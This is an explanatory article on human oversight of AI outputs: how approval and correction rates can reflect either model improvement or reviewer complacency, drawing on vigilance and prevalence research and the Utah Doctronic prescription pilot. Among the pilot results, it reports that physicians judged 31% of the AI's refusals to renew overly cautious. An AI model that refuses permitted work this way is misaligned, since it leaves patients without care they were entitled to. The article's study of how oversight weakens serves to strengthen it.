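# Reviewer complacency and falling correction rates: telling model improvement from inattentive human oversight

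## What approval and correction rates measure

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect or soon after. The output may be an answer to a customer, a change to a program's code, or a command that a software agent proposes to run. The approval rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers accept unchanged, and the correction rate is the share they change or reject. A fall in the correction rate over several months looks the same whether the AI is making fewer mistakes or is making as many as before while reviewers catch fewer of them.

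A pilot in Utah is a fairly simple example of such review. The health technology company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system takes the patient's details and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in the pilot's first phase.

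Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those refusals overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

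### Decisions that rest on the rates

Figures like these help determine how much review continues. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, requires Doctronic to show consistent safety before the second phase, when clinicians will review prescriptions soon after they are issued instead of before. Two accounts differ on the details, but in both, physicians check less as Doctronic's track record grows. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third.

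Software companies reason similarly. Benjamin Stark reports that people accepted 88% of the feedback from a code-review agent at the company Ona, which led the company to ask whether the agent could approve some code changes outright. Ona then spent two weeks looking for changes where the human reviewer had added nothing beyond approval. That is a reasonable place to look for wasted effort, but a reviewer who adds nothing may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked very hard. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business, interviewed in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, also points out that running agents and people together costs more than running agents alone, so companies always have a commercial reason to remove the people.

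The rates also influence decisions about what an AI system may do. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hope to move on to some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. Other organisations have set formal rules for expanding what a system may do. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets out four levels of autonomy for AI agents. A "Junior" agent needs human approval for each action it recommends, while a "Senior" agent acts first and notifies people afterwards. To move from Junior to Senior, an agent needs four weeks with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted. It must also pass a security audit, have no critical incidents and get approval from the people responsible for it.

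Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which a score from 0 to 100 determines an agent's permissions, from read-only to full access. The rate at which human operators reject the agent's proposed actions caps the safety component of the score. If they reject 30% of the actions, safety can be at most 70. Fewer rejections raise the cap, whatever the reason for the decline. The design also uses other inputs, including test cases with known answers.

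Finally, organisations use agreement to report quality. When Utah announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further and treats acceptance and accuracy as interchangeable. It asks for a 95% *acceptance* rate in its text and lists the same 95% as *accuracy* in its table of promotion criteria. The two rates are equal only if reviewers make no mistakes, or if they wrongly accept as many outputs as they wrongly reject.

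### The formula for the correction rate

Four quantities are enough to show how the rates arise:

- The error rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review.
- The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- The false-correction rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.
- The correction rate, *c*, is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects.

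Take *N* outputs. Of these, *pN* are wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *s* of them, which makes *psN* corrections. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are sound, and the reviewer needlessly changes a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *p*)*fN*. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

*c* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Organisations normally observe only *c*, and one equation cannot determine the other three quantities. A correction rate of 8% could mean that 8% of outputs were wrong and reviewers caught them all, that 40% were wrong and reviewers caught a fifth of them, or that every output was sound and reviewers needlessly changed 8%. A longer log would give a more precise value of *c* but would not show which of these happened.

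The Utah figures show how much the second term can matter. Physicians held back 9% of the recommended renewals, but second physicians found most of those appropriate, which brought the total judged appropriate to 97%. If the second physicians were right, about six of the nine percentage points were false corrections and three were real errors caught. The second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had held back, so these figures would not include any errors among the approved 91%.

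Approval is weak evidence that an output is correct. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had put errors into four of the drafts. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%. Some of them must have edited a faulty draft but left the error in place, and a review log would record that edit as a correction. The study was small and its setting artificial, but it shows that a recorded correction does not prove the reviewer caught the error.

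The formula also assumes that every review ends in either acceptance or correction, so that the approval rate equals 1 − *c*. Real workflows often have other outcomes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. An unused draft in such a system therefore can't be counted as a rejection. Staff use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its prompts, but neither figure is an approval rate in the sense used here.

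### One fall, three explanations

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 AI outputs a month. For simplicity, assume reviewers never change a sound output, so *f* = 0 and the formula reduces to *c* = *p*·*s*. In the first period, 1,000 outputs a month are wrong and the reviewers catch 800 of them, a catch rate of 80%. In a later period, with the same number of outputs, they make only 400 corrections a month. The correction rate has halved, from 8% to 4%, and at least three different situations could explain the fall.

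| | Errors before review | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Later period, case A | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Later period, case B | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Later period, case C | 800 | 50% | 400 | 400 |

In case A, the model makes half as many errors and the reviewers are as good as before. In case B, the model has not changed, but the reviewers catch half as large a share of its errors, and three times as many get through.

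Case C is probably the easiest to overlook, because the model has improved, making 800 errors instead of 1,000. But reviewers now miss 50% of the errors instead of 20%, so the number of missed errors doubles from 200 to 400. A test of the model on its own would correctly show progress, and a manager could cite it as confirmation that the falling correction rate was good news, even though the people who receive the outputs would be worse off.

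The result in case C holds for a range of error counts. With *f* = 0, the number of missed errors is the total number of errors minus the 400 corrections, so it stays at 200 or below only if the model makes no more than 600 errors. If the model makes more than 600 but fewer than 1,000, it has improved, yet more errors get through than before. One therefore has to know how much the model improved to tell whether fewer errors get through.

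The approval rate in this example rises from 92% to 96%, which takes the system past the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% threshold in all three cases. The other promotion criteria might still prevent its promotion. If they did not, and the system began to act before anyone reviewed its work, the 400 corrections a month would come too late, and 500 errors a month would take effect in case A and 1,000 in case B. The AWS rule also fails to distinguish the cases. If each percentage point of rejections lowers the cap on the safety score by one point, as the rule's example suggests, the cap rises from 92 to 96 in every case.

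One simplification in the example is *f* = 0, which means that reviewers never change sound outputs. If the model had instead made only 500 errors in the first period, reviewers might have caught 400 of them and also made 400 needless changes to sound outputs. If they then stopped making the needless changes and nothing else changed, corrections would fall from 800 to 400 while missed errors stayed at 100. This fall would be harmless, and reviewers would save some time.

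The other is the constant volume of 10,000. Rates don't show changes in volume, which AI tends to increase. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

### What can make the rate fall

A drop in corrections has several possible causes, and more than one may operate at once:

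- The model makes fewer errors on the same kind of work, so *p* falls.
- Reviewers catch less because they check less carefully, have less time or have lost some of their skill, so *s* falls.
- The errors that remain are subtler, so *s* falls even though reviewers try as hard as before.
- The cases are easier. Here *p* falls, but the model would do no better than before on the old cases.
- Standards have loosened, and reviewers let through what they would once have changed. Whether this lowers *s* or *f* depends on whether the old changes were needed.

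Two terms from research on automation describe how human oversight can fail. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. The standard matters because checking a better system less often may be sensible. Automation bias means following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. For example, a reviewer may spend a long time on an AI-written credit assessment and still never form an independent view of the borrower.

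The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites classic flight simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55%, even when the information they needed was in front of them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias. *The oversight paradox* also argues that reviewers lose skill when AI does the work they used to practise on. A lawyer who has only reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years may no longer notice what a contract leaves out, which would lower the catch rate even if the lawyer's attention never lapsed.

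When a model improves, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). In case C, the fall in *p* may therefore be part of the reason for the fall in *s*.

Real records have the same ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved more AI-written code as they gained experience with it, but the study had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule out that the code had improved. A high approval rate at a single point in time is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

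### A steady rate can hide a decline

The correction rate can also stay the same while both the model and its reviewers get worse. In the first period, the model made 1,000 errors a month and reviewers corrected 800. Suppose the model then starts making 1,600 errors a month, perhaps after an update or because it now handles harder tasks, while the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. Reviewers still make 800 corrections a month and the correction rate stays at 8%, but missed errors rise from 200 to 800. The decline could go unnoticed even if the two changes didn't cancel out exactly, because a rate that varies between 7% and 9% looks stable on most dashboards.

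A rising correction rate can also mislead. If the model still makes 1,000 errors but more careful reviewers catch 950 of them instead of 800, the rate rises to 9.5% and only 50 errors get through. Under a rule like the AWS one, the cap on the agent's safety score would drop even though its users were better protected.

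## Why reviewers catch fewer errors when errors are rare

Much of the evidence on missed rare events comes from visual search experiments, in which people look at a series of crowded pictures and report whether each contains a target. Prevalence is the share of pictures that contain one. When people review AI outputs, the targets are errors and prevalence is the error rate, *p*.

### How much rarity matters

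Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the best-known of these experiments in 2005, with displays that loosely resembled airport baggage scans. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found a similar pattern when people looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds and food. Participants missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

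The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in daily practice and 12% in the later session.

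Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted *R*² = 0.92), so each halving of the frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

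This pattern gives a rough estimate for the team that reviews 10,000 outputs a month. In the two laboratory experiments, searchers' catch rate fell four or five percentage points each time prevalence halved. In case C, the model improved from 1,000 errors to 800, about a third of a halving. At the laboratory rate, the team's catch rate would fall from 80% to about 78%. Even if the effect were three times as strong, it would fall only about five points. The catch rate in case C fell to 50%, so rarity alone is not a plausible explanation.

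In case A, where errors halve, the same estimate puts the catch rate at about 75%. Reviewers would then miss about 125 errors instead of 100, still well below the original 200. The estimate is crude because it applies figures from picture search to reading text or code, but it suggests that rarity alone seldom lowers the catch rate enough to cancel out a real improvement in the model.

The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter more than the overall error rate. Mammography has a similar problem. About 0.5% of screened cases show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one of its signs. In the running example, 0.15% of outputs would be 15 a month. A reviewer might correct common mistakes every day and still miss most errors of a type that appears ten times a month. However, Airport Scanner is a game, and some of its rare items may also have been harder to see.

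### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes two ways a catch rate can fall. Suppose each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some errors look fine. The reviewer corrects any output that raises suspicion above a certain threshold.

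Discrimination, or *d*′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If *d*′ shrinks, the reviewer has become worse at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. If the threshold rises instead, the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before making a correction.

In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the threshold lies *k* standard deviations above the average for sound outputs. The catch rate and the false-correction rate are then

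*s* = Φ(*d*′ − *k*) and *f* = Φ(−*k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A higher threshold lowers both rates. Weaker discrimination at the same threshold lowers only the catch rate.

The difference affects what a manager sees. The table drops the assumption that *f* = 0. It starts with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and needlessly changes 5% of sound outputs. The model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs throughout.

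| | *d*′ | *k* | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Corrections | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.49 | 1.64 | 80% | 5% | 1,250 | 200 |
| Stricter threshold | 2.49 | 2.33 | 56% | 1% | 650 | 440 |
| Weaker discrimination | 1.81 | 1.64 | 56% | 5% | 1,010 | 440 |

The reviewer misses 440 errors in both of the later situations. But corrections fall by almost half with the stricter threshold and by only about a fifth with weaker discrimination, because a stricter reviewer also stops making needless changes. A stricter threshold would therefore make the model seem to have improved much more than weaker discrimination would, although the model has not changed.

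Rarity seems to mainly affect people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one of around 50%. People used a much stricter threshold when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discrimination did not change reliably (difference 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

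The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. The smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence on the effect of an error rate falling from, say, 20% to 10%.

Rarity also affects how long people look. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that searchers have a second threshold for when to give up and answer "no target". In their data, time spent on displays without a target varied with prevalence, but time taken to find a target did not. A reviewer might therefore notice a doubtful figure and let it pass, or might stop reading before reaching it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence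 effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual combined result as fewer correct detections, fewer false alarms and shorter searches.

The shift may be weaker for the many AI reviewers who rarely find out whether an approval was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They attribute this to constant confirmation of "nothing there", which strengthens the expectation that targets are rare.

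In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift goes the other way. As a category becomes rarer, people widen their idea of it to include borderline cases, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who behaved like this would start to correct outputs that once seemed acceptable, and the extra false corrections would hide part of the model's improvement. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has tended to weaken or remove the stricter threshold without reversing it. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed the rarest targets at three times the rate of the common ones.

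### Hasty responses

Fleck and Mitroff nonetheless argued that many of these misses happen because people get used to pressing the key for "no target", press it too soon and then realise they had seen a target. To test this, they gave ten of their 20 participants an extra key that reversed the previous answer. Before any reversals, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%, about as many as the other group. After the reversals, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. About 94% of the reversals corrected misses.

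Response times in the other group also suggested haste. Participants answered 0.23 seconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a successful detection. They slowed down after a miss, even though they weren't told about it, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had made a mistake.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct themselves, which is probably too strong. A group of ten could easily fail to reveal a moderate effect, and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. Participants also averaged less than three seconds per answer, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff noted this difference and doubted that prevalence explained misses in radiology, but Evans and colleagues later found a large effect there.

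The objection is strongest for quick decisions, such as approving an agent's command with a single keystroke. A short delay before the command runs, or an undo option, might let reviewers correct some of the errors they miss. Neither would help much when a reviewer reads a long draft and never notices a wrong figure in it.

### Time on task

Catch rates can also fall within a single session. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of this decline in 1948. In the Mackworth clock, one of the best-known tasks, people watch a moving pointer for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a robust decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

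The review also reproduces results from three early laboratories. During sessions of up to two hours, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, from about 72% to just over 50% in another, and from about 67% to just over 50% in the third. These drops are larger than the one or two points that rarity would explain in case C.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people lose discrimination during a session or only raise their threshold. Parasuraman (1979) asked listeners to pick out rare targets from sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute. Depending on the task, the target was either a tone inside a burst of noise or a tone slightly louder than usual, which listeners could recognise only by remembering the usual tone. Detections and false alarms fell in both tasks at both speeds, which suggests a stricter threshold. Discrimination worsened only when listeners had to judge loudness at the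 faster rate. Someone who checks AI outputs quickly against a remembered policy may lose discrimination in a similar way.

See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that discrimination declined in a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that some of these declines could be artefacts. If people almost never raise false alarms, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall. A stricter threshold then only reduces detections, which looks the same as weaker discrimination. The same problem arises in AI review when *f* is already close to zero.

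A person may also stop paying attention for a while. According to *The vigilance decrement*, such lapses lower both detections and false alarms, so they are hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with weaker discrimination. Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large dataset in 2022 and found evidence for lapses where earlier work had reported a loss of discrimination. In AI review, a lapse would be a run of outputs that the reviewer approved without reading.

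These findings apply more directly to people who watch an agent work in real time than to people who read finished drafts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, while medical and security screeners study images that stay in view until they choose to move on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. Reviewers of finished drafts can still tire and start to skim, but estimating how much their detection declines requires measurements of review work itself.

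### Divided attention and lost skill

Some of the largest drops in detection come from experiments in which people monitor automation while doing other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

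People with the constant routine caught 33% of its failures, and people with the variable routine caught 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. They could therefore see the failures, but they paid too little attention to the constant routine when they had other work to do.

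In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later studies and found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it. Complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias also affected experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

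Divided attention could produce a fall as large as those in cases B and C. When a model seems to be doing well, managers may give its reviewers more outputs to check or other duties. A model that performs steadily from month to month is also more like the constant routine than the variable one.

Loss of skill probably develops more slowly, and it weakens reviewers' ability to tell errors from correct output, so a rest or a lighter workload would not undo it. *Chest auscultation*, an article on smart stethoscopes, warns that clinicians who defer to software may never learn to interpret heart and lung sounds. It also suggests that clinicians who already have the skill could sharpen it by comparing their own judgement with the software's. The article gives no measurements for either possibility, and clinicians' performance had begun to decline before smart stethoscopes appeared.

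### Trials with wrong AI outputs

The experiments so far used pictures, sounds and simple automation. Two randomised trials published in 2026 gave professionals wrong recommendations, presented as an AI system's. Neither trial tested whether people miss more errors when errors become rarer, so applying the visual search findings to AI review is still an extrapolation. The trials do show how well people correct an AI system they have reason to doubt.

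Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

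With the harsh mark, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.58 points under the AI label. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the difference between labels was 0.30 points, or about 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient mark, the gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which was not a significant difference. This estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a joint analysis of both versions, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

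A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. On average, teachers removed only about half of a harsh error and somewhat less of a lenient one, even with the answer key in front of them. Most of this under-correction also occurred when they believed a colleague had given the mark. The AI label increased this existing reluctance to correct, but only for one kind of error, a difference that a single catch rate can hide.

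Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness in an algorithm as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability after regrading the work, and they rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the estimates for some subgroups overlap. Each teacher made only one decision, so the trial provides evidence of automation bias but cannot show complacency developing over time.

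In the second trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then gave them four blocks of ten recordings in which its accuracy was 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the visual display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

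Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors. They would have caught 50% by guessing at random. Rarity can't explain these misses, because errors became more common as the trial went on.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which was meant to keep them thinking independently. This did not help, as their final answers in the last block were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. Yet their first answers, given while hearing and seeing the same mismatched recordings, did not get significantly worse across the blocks, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason their final answers declined. After the first block, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one more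 often than the reverse. Participants in both groups became less confident in their own judgement as the AI got worse.

Schlicker and colleagues note that the trial used an isolated task, that reliability collapsed unusually fast, and that a real malfunction might be subtler. Even so, only 12.5% of participants reported a decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

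A record of their decisions would have shown the change more clearly. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants 81%, so their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones by about nine percentage points. Helpful changes could make up at most ten points, because only one recommendation in ten was wrong, so harmful changes could make up at most 19. The correction rate was therefore no more than 29% in the first block, compared with 58% in the last. Participants were correcting the AI at least twice as often as at the start, but most of them did not notice that it had become less reliable.

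## Other causes: justified trust, subtler errors and changed cases

Most of the experiments described so far count a missed error against the person who missed it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. Someone who watches several instruments has to divide their time, and a fault can appear on one while they are properly looking at another, so even an ideal monitor misses some faults. Moray and Inagaki argued that to show a person was complacent, researchers have to work out how much checking the situation called for and then show that the person did less. In 2003 Moray named the opposite failing scepticism, which means checking more than the situation calls for.

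A better AI may need less checking, so reviewers may be doing what they should even if the correction rate falls because they catch a smaller share of its errors.

### The dispute over complacency

Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency". They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

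Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several simultaneous tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best way was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention in a way that carried a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit this pattern.

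They had also used 24 participants and an eye tracker to repeat the 1993 experiment, in which people caught only a third of the failures of an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant. The group whose routine had constant, high reliability again caught the fewest failures. This group went longer between looks at the automated gauges than the others did, and these gaps grew for about the first half hour and then shrank. The group did not report more trust in the automation, but with only six people per group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

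This is evidence against the idea that people relax more the longer a system works well. It is weaker evidence against complacency as Moray defined it, because people who are improving may still look too seldom to meet the standard.

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted in their 2010 review that judging complacency requires a standard, but they doubted that knowing where people look is enough to judge it. In one experiment they cite, people missed failures in an automated task even though the researchers kept it in view during their manual work. A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Likewise, a log may record that a reviewer opened a draft and scrolled to the end, but not whether the reviewer read it.

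A standard is easier to set when someone can list what a proper check involves. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look up to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many each participant skipped. An organisation could do the same for AI outputs that cite sources or quote figures. This is harder for long advice, where an error could be anywhere, or could be something the AI left out.

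### How much checking is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how a well-judged reduction in checking would look in the records. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a reviewer who spends effort *e* on each output catches a share of the errors equal to

*s* = 1 − exp(−*e*/τ)

where τ measures how hard the errors are to find. Effort of τ catches 63% of them and effort of 2τ catches 86%, so each further unit of effort finds less than the one before. Each missed error costs *L* and each unit of effort costs *k*. The expected cost per output is then

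*pL*·exp(−*e*/τ) + *ke*

More effort shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the last unit of effort saves exactly what it costs, or (*pL*/τ)·exp(−*e*/τ) = *k*. Since exp(−*e*/τ) is the share of errors missed, this gives

1 − *s* = *k*τ/(*pL*)

Multiplying both sides by *p* gives the share of all outputs that are missed errors:

*p*(1 − *s*) = *k*τ/*L*

The right-hand side does not contain the error rate, so while *p* is above *k*τ/*L*, a reviewer who checks exactly as much as is worthwhile misses the same number of errors however good the AI is. Once *p* falls below *k*τ/*L*, even a little checking isn't worth the effort, and the reviewer does best not to check at all.

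If *k*τ/*L* is 2% and the error rate is 10%, the best catch rate is 80% and the correction rate is 8%, as in the first period of the running example. If the AI's error rate then halves to 5%, the best catch rate falls to 60% and the correction rate to 3%. Missed errors still make up 2% of outputs. The table gives the figures for 10,000 outputs a month.

| Errors before review | Best effort | Best catch rate | Corrections | Errors missed |
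|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.61τ | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 800 | 1.39τ | 75% | 600 | 200 |
| 600 | 1.10τ | 67% | 400 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.92τ | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

If corrections fall from 800 to 400 and reviewers check exactly as much as they should, the AI now makes 600 errors. In case C, where the AI makes 800 errors, reviewers caught 50% of them, when the best catch rate would be 75%. In case B they caught 40%, when the best rate would still be 80%. By this standard, reviewers checked too little in both cases, unless the costs or the errors themselves had changed.

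The table also shows that as the AI improves from 1,000 errors to 200, all of the benefit goes to the reviewers, who spend less time on each output. A manager who expected fewer complaints would be disappointed, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same result from the mathematics of search and includes the time repairing an error takes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. With these figures, checking is not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

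### What depends on the curve

The constant number of missed errors follows from the assumed curve, and other plausible curves give different results. Some errors may be much harder to find than others, so the last few take very long. The curve *s* = *e*/(*e* + τ) has this property. If the costs are set so that the best catch rate is again 80% at a 10% error rate, halving the error rate lowers the best catch rate to about 72%. Missed errors then fall from 2% to 1.4% of outputs, so users get part of the benefit.

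Review can also mean working through a fixed list, such as nine figures in a report, where each item checked adds the same amount to the catch rate. The best choice is then to check everything or nothing. Suppose a full check is worthwhile only if more than 6% of outputs are wrong. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best choice switches from checking everything to checking nothing, so the correction rate drops from 10% to zero and missed errors rise from none to 5% of outputs. The organisation saves more on review than it loses through errors, but users receive worse outputs.

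Lijo also considers a reviewer who stops at the first error found. In that case, missed errors rise slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% of drafts when 30% are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. Lijo proves that for any curve, believing errors are rarer never makes more checking worthwhile.

So we should expect the catch rate to fall when sensible reviewers check an improving AI. How far it should fall has to be measured, and few organisations are likely to know how their own reviewers' catch rate changes as the AI improves.

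### Reviewers who bear less of the cost

The calculation assumes that the reviewer cares about a missed error as much as the organisation does. Reviewers often have less at stake. A customer who gets wrong advice may never complain, or may complain to another department months later, while the reviewer's queue is visible every day.

If the reviewer bears only half of *L* for a missed error, the threshold *k*τ/*L* doubles to 4%. The catch rate that is best for the reviewer is then 60% at an error rate of 10%, but 20% at an error rate of 5%. In the second case, the correction rate is 1% and missed errors make up 4% of outputs. The organisation would want a catch rate of 60%, with missed errors at 2% of outputs. The reviewer has responded sensibly to the incentives but checks too little by the organisation's standard, so whether this counts as complacency depends on whether the standard is based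 on the reviewer's losses or the organisation's.

A heavier workload also raises *k*, because reviewers have more other uses for each minute they spend on an output. Reviewers would be checking the amount that is best for them if *k* had tripled in case B, or only doubled in case C. A manager who responds to a good month by doubling each reviewer's queue could plausibly cause the doubling in case C.

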